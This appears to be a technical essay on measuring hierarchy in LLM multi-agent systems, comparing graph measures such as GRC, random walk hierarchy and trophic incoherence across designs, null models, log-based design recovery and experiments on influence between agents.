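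The layered network fails because some of its superiors are unranked relative to each other. Agents 3 and 4 both answer to agents 1 and 2, neither of which stands above the other. If 1 and 2 give conflicting instructions, no higher agent can resolve the conflict. The other two pairs in the middle layer have the same problem. Agents 6 and 7 have three unranked direct superiors, and agents 1 and 2 have no common superior, which brings the total to five failures among the 21 pairs.

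| Design | Linked pairs beyond the necessary six | Pairs without a lowest common superior |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 0 |
| Star | 0 | 0 |
| Binary tree | 0 | 0 |
| Layered (2-3-2) | 6 | 5 |
| Fully connected acyclic | 15 | 0 |

The fully connected acyclic design passes the second test despite its many links, because one member of every pair is above the other. A star with its links reversed has only six links but fails the test, because none of the 15 pairs of outer agents has a common superior.

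Together, the two conditions rule out a second boss. Suppose an efficient, connected group contained an agent with two bosses. The bosses would need a common superior, possibly one of themselves. The routes from that superior through each boss to the agent would then form a loop if link direction is ignored. But a connected group with only N − 1 links has no such loops, since any link in a loop could be removed without disconnecting anyone. Every agent therefore has at most one boss, which leaves exactly the arborescences. Krackhardt's conditions thus require a single chain of command to each agent but don't restrict how many subordinates a superior has.

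## How direction, replies, group size and chance change the scores

The scores so far are for groups of seven agents in which every link runs from the agent that gives an instruction to the agent that receives it, and no agent replies. Published systems often differ on all three points. Changing one point at a time shows which measures depend on it.

### Reversing the links

Suppose the workers in the star report to the hub, as they do in Li and colleagues' design. Each worker then reaches one agent and the hub reaches none. Only the hub falls short of the highest reach, by one agent, so GRC is 1/36, or 0.03. In the reversed tree, the four workers each reach two agents, the managers each reach one and the root reaches none. The shortfalls add up to 4, so GRC is 4/36, or 0.11.

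| Measure | Star | Star reversed | Tree | Tree reversed | Chain, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRC | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Random walk hierarchy | 1.16 | 0.41 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| Treeness | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Arborescence score | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient of outgoing links | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Flow hierarchy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
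| Trophic incoherence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reversing the chain changes none of its scores because the result is the same graph with the agents numbered differently. This is also true of the layered network and both fully connected designs.

Reversing every link doesn't affect the measures based on cycles, since a reversed cycle is still a cycle. Trophic incoherence doesn't change either, because the order of the levels also reverses and every link fits them as well as before. A researcher who uses these measures therefore doesn't have to decide which way the links should point, as long as they all follow the same convention. But the measures also can't distinguish a group with one boss and six subordinates from a group with six bosses and one subordinate.

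The older version of trophic incoherence does depend on direction, because it places all agents that receive from nobody on one level. *Digraphs are different* (2019) points out that one can also count levels from the agents that send to nobody. For the earlier group of a planner, a writer, an editor and a style adviser, this lowers the score from 0.41 to 0, because the editor is then the only starting point and every link spans exactly one level.

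Mones and colleagues start each link at the node that has more effect on the other, so the links in their food webs run from predator to prey, against the flow of energy. When a judge reads six answers and picks one, the links point from the workers to the judge, because the workers' texts affect what the judge writes and the judge's text affects no other agent. The GRC is then only 0.03. That is a fair description of influence among the agents, but the judge alone decides what the user sees. Adding the final answer to the graph as an eighth node raises the GRC only to 3/49, or 0.06, because the workers then reach two nodes and the judge reaches one.

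### Adding replies

If every worker in the star answers the hub, all seven agents can reach one another and GRC is 0. Each link forms a cycle with its reply, so the cycle-based measures are 0. Each agent receives as many links as it sends, so trophic incoherence is 1, the value Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues give for undirected networks in general.

Random walk hierarchy is also 0. A walker on a worker still moves to the hub with probability 1/6. The hub now has six incoming links, one from each worker, so a walker on the hub moves to any given worker with probability 1/6 × 1 = 1/6. If every agent starts with the same density of walkers, 6 × 1/6 = 1 unit moves from the six workers to the hub each round, and 1 unit moves back. The distribution therefore stays even, and an even distribution scores 0.

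The same happens in every design with full replies. Each agent has as many incoming links as outgoing ones, so a walker moves from i to j as often as from j to i, and the net flow between them is zero. The two-way chain, star and tree in *Topology Matters* would therefore get the same scores on these measures as its fully connected group.

Undirected GRC and the Gini coefficient still separate the designs:

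| Design with full replies | Directed GRC | Random walk hierarchy | Undirected GRC | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Binary tree | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Chain | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Layered (2-3-2) | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Fully connected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Gini coefficient creates a new ambiguity, however, because it gives the two-way star and the one-way layered network the same score. In the star, the hub has six outgoing links and each worker has one, so the differences between pairs of agents add up to 6 × 5 = 30. Dividing by 7 agents times 12 links gives 0.36. The layered network also has 12 links and differences that add up to 30, so it scores 0.36 too.

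Most systems have some replies but not all possible ones, and the effect of a single reply varies greatly with the structure. If the last agent in a chain returns the product to the first for approval, the chain becomes a ring. GRC falls from 0.58 to 0, random walk hierarchy falls from 1.45 to 0, and trophic incoherence rises from 0 to 1, the value that *Strong Connectivity in Real Directed Networks* (2022) gives for directed cycles. In a star, a worker that replies to the hub can reach as many agents as the hub does, but the other five workers still reach nobody, so GRC falls only to 5/6, or 0.83. Each further reply lowers it by another 1/6.

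In the tree, how much a reply lowers GRC depends on who receives it. If a worker replies to its own manager, GRC falls from 0.89 to 0.83. If the worker replies directly to the root instead, GRC falls to 0.61, because the worker and its manager can then both reach every other agent.

Random walk hierarchy reacts to a single reply in a stranger way. When one worker in the star answers the hub, the score falls moderately, from 1.16 to 0.98, but the walkers now collect on that worker:

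| Agent | Density with no replies | Density with one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 3.85 | 1.00 |
| Answering worker | 0.53 | 3.37 |
| Each other worker | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When only one worker replies to the hub, that reply is the hub's only incoming link, so every walker on the hub moves to that worker in the next round. The method therefore treats the worker as the source of the hub's instructions. The overall score still indicates a fairly hierarchical group, but the ranking puts the wrong agent at the top.

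### Three ways to handle replies

The first remedy is to weight each link, for example by the number of messages. This works for trophic incoherence. A star whose instructions have a weight of 1 and whose replies have a weight of 0.01 scores 0.04, like the earlier example in which a manager sent 100 messages and got one back.

Weights work less well for the other two measures. In Mones and colleagues' weighted GRC, a worker reaches each colleague through the hub, along links with strengths of 0.01 and 1. The worker's credit for each colleague is the average of those strengths, about 0.5. The star scores 0.58. Even if the replies become arbitrarily weak, the score only approaches 7/12, the score of a one-way chain. It returns to 1.00 only when the replies are removed.

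In the two-way star, weakening all the replies by the same factor leaves the random walk hierarchy score at 0. Czégel and Palla's weighted formula uses each link's share of the receiver's total input and its share of the sender's total output. Each reply is still one sixth of what the hub receives and all of what its worker sends. In the star with a single reply, the worker that replies still ranks highest, however weak its reply is.

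The unit of weight also matters. A hub might assign a task in 20 words and get back a report of 500. If edges are weighted by word count, the trophic levels put the workers above the hub. Incoherence is only 0.15, so the graph is strongly directed, but the direction is upwards, from the workers to the hub.

The second remedy is to label each link as an instruction or a report and score only the instructions. This restores the one-way scores exactly. However, someone has to sort the messages, and many are both. For example, a reviewer who writes that the login test fails and needs fixing is reporting a fact and giving an order. The labels have to be based on content, because if the researcher labels messages by the sender's rank in the design, the score merely repeats the design. Leaving out reports also hides cases in which a worker's report changes the hub's next instruction.

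The third remedy is to use the order of events, counting A as reaching B only if the messages along the path were sent in the right sequence. Suppose the hub instructs six workers and they all answer. The hub reaches six agents, while each worker reaches only the hub and so falls five short. The six shortfalls add up to 30, so GRC is 0.83 instead of 0. But if the hub then sends a second set of instructions, each worker's answer can affect everyone, and GRC is 0 again. The score therefore depends on how much of the run the researcher includes.

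Giving each agent a separate node in every round avoids cycles, but it raises the hierarchy score because earlier nodes can reach more nodes than later ones. For example, if seven equal agents all write to one another in two rounds, the graph has 21 nodes, one for each agent at the start and after each round. Each node at the start can reach 13 later nodes, each node after the first round can reach 6, and each node at the end can reach none. GRC is therefore 140/400, or 0.35, although no agent has an advantage over the others.

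### Group size

Random walk hierarchy is meant to put the tree first, but this depends on the size of the group:

| Agents | Binary tree | Chain | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 1.54 | 1.45 | 1.16 |
| 15 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 31 | 1.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

With three agents, the binary tree and the star are the same graph, a manager with two workers, and the chain scores higher. By Czégel and Palla's formulas, the chain's score peaks at 1.46 with six agents and the star's at 1.20 with five. Agent teams are often about this size, so the measure separates trees from chains least clearly where people would most often want to use it. Scores also can't be compared across group sizes, since a star of seven agents scores 1.16 and a chain of fifteen scores almost the same, 1.20.

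GRC depends less on size. A chain scores 0.75 with three agents, 0.58 with seven and 0.54 with fifteen. In *Hierarchy in directed random networks*, Mones (2012) derives a formula for regular trees. For binary trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 agents, it gives 1, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.92, and the score approaches 1 as the tree grows. A complete binary tree therefore scores lowest at seven agents, the size used in the test set, so the gap between the tree and the star is largest there.

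A score can also depend on whether separate groups are counted as one system. Two separate stars of seven agents each score 1.16 on the random walk measure and 1.00 on GRC. Czégel and Palla prove that combining two unconnected networks with the same random walk score leaves that score unchanged, so the stars still score 1.16 when counted as one system of fourteen. GRC drops to 0.43, because neither hub can reach the other's team.

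### Scores that arise by chance

A group whose links formed at random can also have a high score. Mones and colleagues found average scores of about 0.06 for Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every possible link is equally likely, and 0.13 for scale-free random networks. Those networks had 2,000 nodes with an average of three outgoing links per node, and the averages differ at other densities.

Mones explains why. In a large random network with more than one link per node, a core forms whose members can all reach one another. Let s be the share of nodes that the core can reach, and k the average number of outgoing links. For Erdős–Rényi graphs, s satisfies

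s = 1 − e^(−ks)

By symmetry, the share of nodes that can reach the core is also s. GRC is then roughly the share of nodes that can reach the core but can't be reached from it, which is s(1 − s). With three links per node, s is 0.94 and the formula gives 0.056, close to the measured 0.058. With about 1.4 links per node, s is 0.5 and the formula gives its maximum, 0.25. With five links per node, almost every node is in the core and the result is below 0.01.

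In small groups, chance produces far higher scores. There are 15 ways to place two links among three agents:

| Result | Number of networks | GRC |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instructs two | 3 | 1.00 |
| Chain | 6 | 0.75 |
| Two agents instruct one | 3 | 0.25 |
| Two agents instruct each other, one idle | 3 | 0.25 |

The average GRC for three agents is 0.60, ten times the 0.06 for large Erdős–Rényi graphs. Someone who compared a three-agent GRC of 0.6 with 0.06 would mistake an average result for strong evidence of hierarchy.

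A null model is a set of randomised networks that shows what chance would produce, and it should resemble the network under study. The usual null model keeps each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links. Mones and colleagues pick two links, A → B and C → D, swap their ends to get A → D and C → B, and repeat this ten times for every link. They make 100 randomised versions of each real network. One peer-to-peer network of 10,876 computers has a GRC of 0.598, almost the same as the average of 0.597 for its randomised versions. An electronic circuit has a lower GRC, 0.424, but this is far above the average of 0.05 for its randomised versions.

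Czégel and Palla express the difference as a z-score:

z = (observed score − average random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

Regulatory networks, which describe how genes control one another, have some of the highest random walk scores in the collection, but all their z-scores are negative. Citation networks have moderate random walk scores but very high z-scores. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues likewise found that most of their 125 real networks fell within the range of random graphs on their three measures. They conclude that hierarchical order may often be a by-product of random fluctuations.

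### Why z-scores fail for small designs

The z-score compares a network's score with the scores of random networks in which every agent has the same numbers of incoming and outgoing links. For some designs, no other network has those numbers, so the z-score is undefined. In the one-way star, for example, only the hub sends links and each worker receives exactly one, so all six links must come from the hub. The average random score then equals the observed score and the standard deviation is 0, which makes the z-score 0/0.

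Cloteaux, LaMar and colleagues (2012), in *Threshold Digraphs*, give a general test. A network is the only one with its numbers of links exactly when it contains neither of two patterns:

1. Four agents have links A → B and C → D but lack A → D and C → B. Exchanging the ends of the two links gives a different network.
2. Three agents form a one-way ring and have no other links among them. Reversing the ring gives a different network.

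Both fully connected designs pass. The reciprocal design has no missing links, so neither pattern can occur. The acyclic design cannot contain rings. The first pattern would require A to come before B, B before C (because C → B is missing), C before D, and D before A (because A → D is missing). No order satisfies all four conditions.

The chain and the tree have alternatives with the same numbers of links, but too few for a convincing test. The chain's set has 309 networks. Of these, 120 are chains with the middle agents in some order, and in the rest some middle agents form separate cycles. GRC averages 0.39 across the set with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the chain's z-score is only 1.06. The tree's set has 42 networks, with an average of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.22, and the tree's z-score is 0.83. No network in either set scores higher than the original design. But 39 per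 cent of the chain's set and 14 per cent of the tree's set tie with the original, so neither design comes near the 98 per cent confidence that Mones and colleagues require. In a small group, a low z-score may only mean that the numbers of links left little room for variation.

The method used to generate the alternatives also matters. A common one, the configuration model, joins the loose ends of links at random. *Metrics for Graph Comparison* (2019) warns that this can link a node to itself or create several links between the same two nodes. Allowing such links would provide alternatives for the fully connected designs, but a network in which agents write to themselves is hardly a realistic alternative to a team. The star would still have no alternatives, since all the outgoing ends belong to the hub. Exchanging ends can miss some networks unless one also reverses rings of three, as *The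 Connection between the Number of Realizations for Degree Sequences and Majorization* (2012) explains. With only 42 or 309 alternatives, it is simpler to list them all.

Other null models keep less of the original network:

| What the null model keeps | Star | Fully connected acyclic | Fully connected reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's numbers of incoming and outgoing links | 1 network | 1 network | 1 network |
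| Who is linked to whom, but not the directions | 64 | 2,097,152 | 1 network |
| Only the numbers of agents and links | 5,245,786 | About 538 billion | 1 network |

If each of the star's links points in a random direction, GRC averages 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.24. The star's z-score is then 2.55, and its GRC is the highest of the 64 networks. This null model tests whether the directions matter, given who talks to whom. It can't be used with the cycle-based measures or trophic incoherence for a star, chain or tree, because those measures give a perfect score whichever way the links point.

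The star looks far more exceptional when it is compared with all networks that have the same numbers of agents and links. Of more than five million such networks, only 7 match its GRC, one for each possible hub. But part of the star's rarity in this comparison comes from having a hub at all, which the designer may have chosen for convenience.

The fully connected reciprocal design has no alternative arrangement of links in any row because all 42 possible links are present. To test such a group against chance, a researcher would need other data, such as message counts that could be shuffled among the links.

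## Whether running agents follow the designed graph

The scores so far describe declared graphs, but a running system can depart from its design in two ways. The logged messages may form a different pattern from the permitted links, and agents may receive messages that don't affect what they write.

### From the design to the log

Liu and colleagues tested whether the log matches the design with MAScope, software that reads the record of a run and infers which class of design produced it. MAScope's main purpose is to diagnose failures. The part that recovers the design has four stages:

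1. Convert the log into a list of messages with their senders, and replace the agents' names with placeholders. Then select about 4,000 tokens of text that are likely to reveal a relation, for example because one agent mentions another.
2. Have a language model list up to 24 relations and cite evidence for each. An agent may control another, use its output, give it feedback, read from a shared pool or work independently.
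3. Check each relation against its evidence with fixed rules. If too many fail, the model gets one chance to repair them. Pattern matching adds reads from the shared pool that the model missed.
4. Give a language model only the table of relations, from which it picks one of the four classes or abstains. Fixed rules then settle the label, with reads from a shared pool taking priority.

Liu and colleagues ran this on two sets of records. The first contains 851 natural runs from three frameworks. The second contains 408 runs of a single LangGraph program, with the same code, log format and agent identifiers throughout, and only the links and the pattern of iteration varied. They used a third set, of 961 runs with inserted faults, to test the diagnosis of failures.

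| Declared class | Natural runs classified correctly | LangGraph runs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Layered | 211 of 256 (ChatDev), 82.4% | 89 of 102, 87.3% |
| Centralised | 160 of 165 (Magentic), 97.0% | 91 of 102, 89.2% |
| Shared message pool | 427 of 430 (MetaGPT), 99.3% | 58 of 102, 56.9% |
| Decentralised | None in the set | 74 of 102, 72.5% |
| All | 798 of 851, 93.8% | 312 of 408, 76.5% |

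MAScope gave no answer for 46 of the LangGraph runs, and 86 per cent of the answers it gave were correct. Guessing would be right for 25 per cent of the LangGraph runs, so the logs contain information about the design.

The lower accuracy on the LangGraph runs comes mostly from the shared message pool, plausibly because its use is clearer in MetaGPT's logs than in the LangGraph logs. Layered runs were easier to recognise in LangGraph than in ChatDev. The two tests used different language models, but this probably explains little of the difference, since gpt-5.4, the model from the first test, got 31 of 40 (77.5 per cent) right on a subset of the LangGraph runs.

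The 93.8 per cent figure is probably too high. Liu and colleagues included a natural run only if the framework's papers, a published survey and a vote by language models that read the run all agreed on its class. Runs in which the agents visibly departed from the design would tend to fail the vote and be excluded, but a test of whether agents follow the design has to include them.

A correct class is also too coarse to determine a hierarchy score. ChatDev's chain counts as layered, as the 2-3-2 network and the binary tree presumably would, yet the seven-agent versions of these designs have GRC scores of 0.58, 0.53 and 0.89. MAScope's list of relations cannot supply the missing detail, because the model may list at most 24 relations and the fully connected reciprocal design has 42 links. MAScope's recovered graph also has a separate node for each turn and no cycles, so it would score 1 on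 every cycle-based measure, whatever the design.

### The ChatDev errors

MAScope misclassified 49 of the natural runs, and 44 of these came from ChatDev, a simulated software company. Liu and colleagues explain that ChatDev's chain can look centralised when the first agent coordinates more than the framework's specification suggests.

Whether these are errors depends on which graph MAScope is supposed to recover. If the aim is to identify the declared graph, all 44 answers are wrong. But if the first agent directed all the others, "centralised" describes the run better than "layered". The first agent may also have only sounded like a coordinator, for example if it wrote a plan for every later stage but the other agents didn't follow it. The accuracy figure cannot separate these cases because every difference from the declared class counts as an error.

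A researcher could start by checking who received the first agent's messages. If only the second agent did, the links still form a chain. The next step would be to change what the first agent wrote about a late stage and see whether the work at that stage changes. The answer matters for most hierarchy measures, as a seven-agent example shows:

| What the first agent does | GRC | Gini coefficient of outgoing links | Trophic incoherence |
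|---|---|---|---|
| Instructs only the second agent, as in a chain | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Also instructs the other five directly | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Instructs all six, who no longer instruct each other | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0 |

The cycle-based measures give 1 in all three cases, so for them it makes no difference whether MAScope was right.

### Why one framework per design is a problem

In the natural runs, every ChatDev run is layered, every Magentic run is centralised and every MetaGPT run has a shared pool. This confounds the framework with the design, so their effects cannot be separated. Software that recognised only the style of a ChatDev log could name the right class without finding out who wrote to whom.

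Liu and colleagues had this problem with a conventional classifier that they trained to predict which of 14 kinds of failure occurred in a run. The classifier used eight features of the communication structure and nine simple statistics, such as log length. They measured its performance by macro-F1, an average over the 14 kinds that penalises both missed failures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.490 when the training and test runs came from the same three frameworks. On a framework missing from its training data, it scored 0.226, and most of its predictions were the two failures most common in the training runs.

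The drop could come from the MetaGPT log or from the shared message pool, because the classifier's training data from ChatDev and Magentic contained neither. The drop therefore doesn't show that the classifier had learned to recognise frameworks. It is also only indirect evidence about how well software can recognise designs, because the classifier predicted failures.

A calibration of hierarchy measures would have the same problem if it took its chains from one framework and its stars from another. If the first framework recorded replies and the second did not, the chain's message graph would have a GRC of 0 and the star's a GRC of 1, and part of this difference would come from the logging. Building every design in one program, as in the LangGraph runs, avoids this problem. However, the designs in those runs still differ in their pattern of iteration as well as their links, and most of the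 runs contain an injected fault, so some agents may have behaved unusually.

### Whether wiring predicts behaviour

Even if the log matches the design, the messages may not have the effects the designer expects. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* tests whether the structure of a chain, a star and a mesh predicts how the agents perform.

The agents maintain a record containing a number, a letter and a level from 1 to 9, and they update it in 12 steps according to three rules. All of them run Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and their context is reset between steps, so errors can travel only through messages. In the chain, each of 12 agents carries out one step. In the star, four workers propose an update at every step and a judge combines their proposals. In the mesh, four agents propose updates, criticise one another's proposals and then vote.

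The predictions come from the matrix described earlier, which adds up how often a signal from one agent would visit the others. Its largest eigenvalue should predict the total error over the 12 steps. The gap between its two largest eigenvalues should predict how quickly disagreement shrinks. Its condition number, the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix can amplify a signal, should predict how far the final number moves if the experimenters shift the input number by 15.

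| | Chain | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Average total error | 2,094 | 1,184 | 1,241 |
| Gap between eigenvalues | 0 | 9.00 | 9.23 |
| Average growth of disagreement (negative means it shrinks) | 0.27 | −3.44 | −1.66 |
| Condition number | 9.95 | 28.61 | 13.00 |
| Average change in the final number | 238 | 444 | 247 |

The condition number predicted the correct order of the errors. The eigenvalue gap correctly predicted that the chain would have the largest error but reversed the star and the mesh. The largest eigenvalue predicted that the chain would have the smallest error, when it had the largest. The paper reports a rank correlation of −1 for this last prediction, but the star and the mesh have the same largest eigenvalue, and treating them as tied gives −0.87.

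The paper attributes the chain's poor result to a small random error that each agent adds. The chain passes these errors on, whereas the star and the mesh combine four proposals at every step. Averaging four independent errors halves their typical size, so the chain should have about twice the error of the other two. The observed ratios are 1.8 and 1.7. The explanation is reasonable, but the paper checks it on the same runs that contradicted the original prediction.

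Three arrangements have only six possible orders, so a prediction without ties has a one in six chance of being exactly right by luck. With three independent predictions of this kind, the chance of at least one exact match by luck is 42 per cent. The paper acknowledges that three ranks have essentially no statistical power. Running each arrangement 100 times makes the averages more precise, but there are still only three arrangements to rank.

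Some of the averages are also imprecise. The growth of disagreement in the mesh has a standard deviation of 42, which gives its average a standard error of about 4. That error is larger than the gap between the mesh's average and either the star's or the chain's, so the mesh could belong anywhere in the order. In the successful prediction, the values for the chain and the mesh differ by 10, with standard errors of about 20 each. The runs therefore show that the star is the most sensitive of the three arrangements, but not which of the other two is more sensitive.

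A similar experiment on the seven-agent test set would be more informative because, with six designs and no ties, a random order would be right only once in 720 times.

### Whether position gives influence

Most hierarchy measures assume that an agent's position in the graph matters. The DeGroot model, a standard account of how groups form opinions, makes this assumption precise. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and those of the agents it reads. The group eventually agrees on a weighted average of the initial opinions, in which more central agents have more weight. For example, suppose seven agents form a star with two-way links, and each gives its own opinion a weight of 60 per cent and divides the rest equally among the agents it reads. The hub's initial opinion then gets half the weight in the final opinion, and each of the six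 workers' initial opinions gets a twelfth.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues compared this forecast with results from groups of 20 agents. The agents ran Gemini 2.0 Flash and discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Most groups communicated over random networks. A separate language model scored how favourable each message was.

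The agents usually came to agree, but the model predicted the right category for their final opinion (for, neutral or against) in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The initial opinions had little effect. In further experiments that began with a large majority on one side, the groups tended to drift against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, probably because of biases in the language model.

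The speed of agreement did follow the graph. In theory, the number of rounds in which disagreement halves is

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights. A value of 0.5 gives one round and a value of 0.9 gives 6.6. The measured times matched this formula closely. The network therefore affected the discussion even though central agents did not determine the result. Random networks rarely have a hub as dominant as a star's, however, so a hub might still have more influence in a star.

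Hubs did have more influence in a study of conventions, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026). In the simulated game, pairs of agents tried to choose the same one of two words. Once 10,000 agents had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some of them with agents that always chose the other word, and measured how many replacements it took to change the convention.

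| Where the replacements are | Very uneven numbers of links | More even numbers of links |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 35% | 15% |

These are medians over different models and pairs of words. They are good evidence that position can matter, because the researchers intervened on some agents and observed the effect on the others. Well-connected agents also have a smaller advantage where links are spread more evenly, as one would expect from a measure of concentration such as the Gini coefficient.

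Two features of the simulation limit what it shows about agent teams. First, its agents chose words using probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four language models, not by running the models live. These probabilities depended on the outcomes of an agent's last five interactions. Second, hubs took part in more conversations, in proportion to their number of links, and this accounted for most of their lead in reaching agreement. Hubs do not have this advantage in a team where every agent speaks once per round.

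### Influence that the links do not determine

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, used a star and a three-level tree of seven agents to judge whether 448 published claims were true. The links run upwards from the agents at the bottom to a hub or a root. The hub reads the reports and makes its own judgement. A formula then combines this judgement with the workers' judgements, using a parameter α to set the weight of the hub's and 1 − α to set the weight of each worker's.

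If all seven agents are equally confident, an α of 0.5 gives the hub one vote out of seven. With an α of 0.75, the hub's judgement counts as much as three workers' judgements, so at least five of the six workers must disagree to overrule it. With an α of 0, the hub's judgement has no weight. The graph is a star in every case, so a hierarchy measure that uses only the links cannot detect these differences in authority.

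Han and colleagues also mixed models. In two of their settings, one branch of workers ran GPT-4o and the other GPT-3.5, so in effect only the hub's model changed:

| Hub | Accuracy of the hub | Agreement with GPT-4o branch | Agreement with GPT-3.5 branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

In all six combinations that Han and colleagues tested, the hub agreed more with workers that ran its own model. They suggest that a hub is more receptive to reasoning that resembles its own. But two copies of a model often make the same mistakes, so they would agree more than two different models even if they never communicated. Comparing the hub's judgements before and after it reads the reports would help separate the two explanations.

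Another reported result is hard to reconcile with the formula. At an α of 0, the hub should adopt the majority view of its workers, weighted by confidence, so the hub and workers should agree about as much as possible. Instead, the reported agreement in the star is lowest at this value. With GPT-3.5, it is 0.62, compared with 0.79 at an α of 0.75.

Influence can also depend on which models disagree. *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* finds that when different models discuss a question, one consistently defers to another only under specific conditions. Smaller models mostly defer to larger ones, but larger models defer more often when the experimenters rotate the answers. Groups of copies of a single model show no consistent order. So a researcher who finds a hierarchy of influence among different models cannot assume that the wiring produced it.

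The roles in the prompts matter too. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents write research proposals. In some groups, every agent saw the whole conversation from the start, while in others the agents wrote the first round without seeing one another's work. The researchers then estimated the effective number of distinct ideas among 50 proposals on each topic.

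| Role in the prompt | Whole conversation visible | First round written separately |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| First-year doctoral students | 2.24 | 2.20 |

The arrangement made a clear difference for senior researchers and almost none for students. The effect of seniority also depended on the arrangement. Groups with a senior leader or several senior experts produced less varied proposals than groups of junior researchers, but when the agents talked as equals, senior researchers produced slightly more variety than junior ones (3.02 compared with 2.89). These results measure variety rather than influence, and the two arrangements differ in timing as well as in what each agent sees. Still, researchers could not attribute the results of a calibration to the links if it also changed the agents' roles.

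### What the design still guarantees

Code can enforce which messages each agent receives, but not how much weight the agent gives them. In Yazici and colleagues' experiments, the program delivered only the messages of an agent's neighbours, while the prompt asked the agent to give its own opinion a weight of 60 or 80 per cent. The final disagreement was twice as large without these numbers, so the request had some effect. Calling an agent "manager" in its prompt is also a request that the agent may not follow.

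The guarantee about messages fails if agents have another channel. For example, if the workers in a one-way star can all edit the same file, they can influence one another even though the declared graph has no links between them.

If the permitted links are the only channels, an agent can affect only those it can reach in the declared graph. This limits each agent's reach but not the hierarchy score. For example, in a star with two-way links, every agent can reach every other, so GRC is 0. But if the workers follow the hub's instructions and the hub ignores their replies, the influence graph is a one-way star with a GRC of 1.

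Acyclic designs guarantee more, because even if some of their links have no effect, the remaining links cannot form a cycle. The influence graph therefore keeps its score of 1 on all the cycle-based measures as long as at least one agent affects another. But GRC can change considerably. If the fourth agent in a seven-agent chain ignores the third, for example, the chain splits in two and GRC drops from 0.58 to 0.33. An acyclic design is good ground truth for the direction of influence, but the amount has to be measured.

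### An intervention test

The closest existing method removes links one at a time. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) blocks one link, reruns the system with the same agents and prompts, and records the change in the task score. Since the score often stays the same, the paper also compares how consistent the final answers are over five runs with the link and five without. It uses the results to train a model that predicts which links and agents a system can do without. Across four methods of designing networks, the reduced networks used 20 to 26 per cent fewer tokens, and their average accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points higher.

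This suggests that many permitted links contribute little to the result, but they may still influence agents. If two agents send a third the same fact, removing either link alone changes nothing, even though the third agent relies on the fact. Li, He and colleagues also count negative contributions to the task score as zero, so a link through which one agent misleads another scores the same as an unused link.

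To measure influence between agents, one can change what an agent writes and record who else changes:

1. Run the system once and save every message.
2. Choose a message from agent A and change one detail that is easy to trace, such as a budget of 4,000 dollars that becomes 7,000. Deliver the altered message to everyone who received the original.
3. Repeat the rest of the run 20 times with the altered message and 20 times with the original. The runs with the original are necessary because a language model's output can vary even when its input stays the same.
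4. For every other agent, compare how often its later output contains the new detail in the two sets of runs. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, A influences that agent.
5. Do the same for each of the other agents.

For a group of seven agents, this takes 7 × 40 = 280 partial runs. Changing the budget shows whether agents pass information on. Changing an instruction would test whether they obey, and inserting a deliberate error would test whether they correct one another. An agent could have a lot of influence in one of these tests and little in another.

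A's reach is the number of agents that respond to it, directly or through intermediaries, so GRC can be computed from these counts. This is safer than turning every effect into a link. A group of seven has 42 ordered pairs of agents, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about two of them would appear to show influence by chance. Suppose a false positive makes the last agent in a chain of seven appear to influence the first, in a system that runs for several rounds. Adding this as a link turns the chain into a ring and lowers its GRC from 0.58 to 0, whereas adding one to the last agent's count lowers it only to 0.56.

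Measures that depend on individual links require a stricter version of the test. The researcher delivers A's altered message only to B and keeps all of B's other incoming messages the same. Any change in B's output then comes directly from A.

Influence may be partial even when every agent follows the design. Suppose each agent passes a change on in four out of five runs, and an agent that responds in 80 per cent of runs counts as 0.8. The first agent in a seven-agent chain then has a reach of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 + 0.33 + 0.26 = 2.95 instead of 6. The same calculation for the other agents and designs gives these scores:

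| Design | GRC if agents always pass changes on | GRC if they do so four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Binary tree | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Chain | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The three designs keep the same order, but the chain's score falls by more than half and the star's by only a fifth, because a change in the chain has to persist through up to six handovers.

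## Using designed systems to calibrate measures for emergent networks

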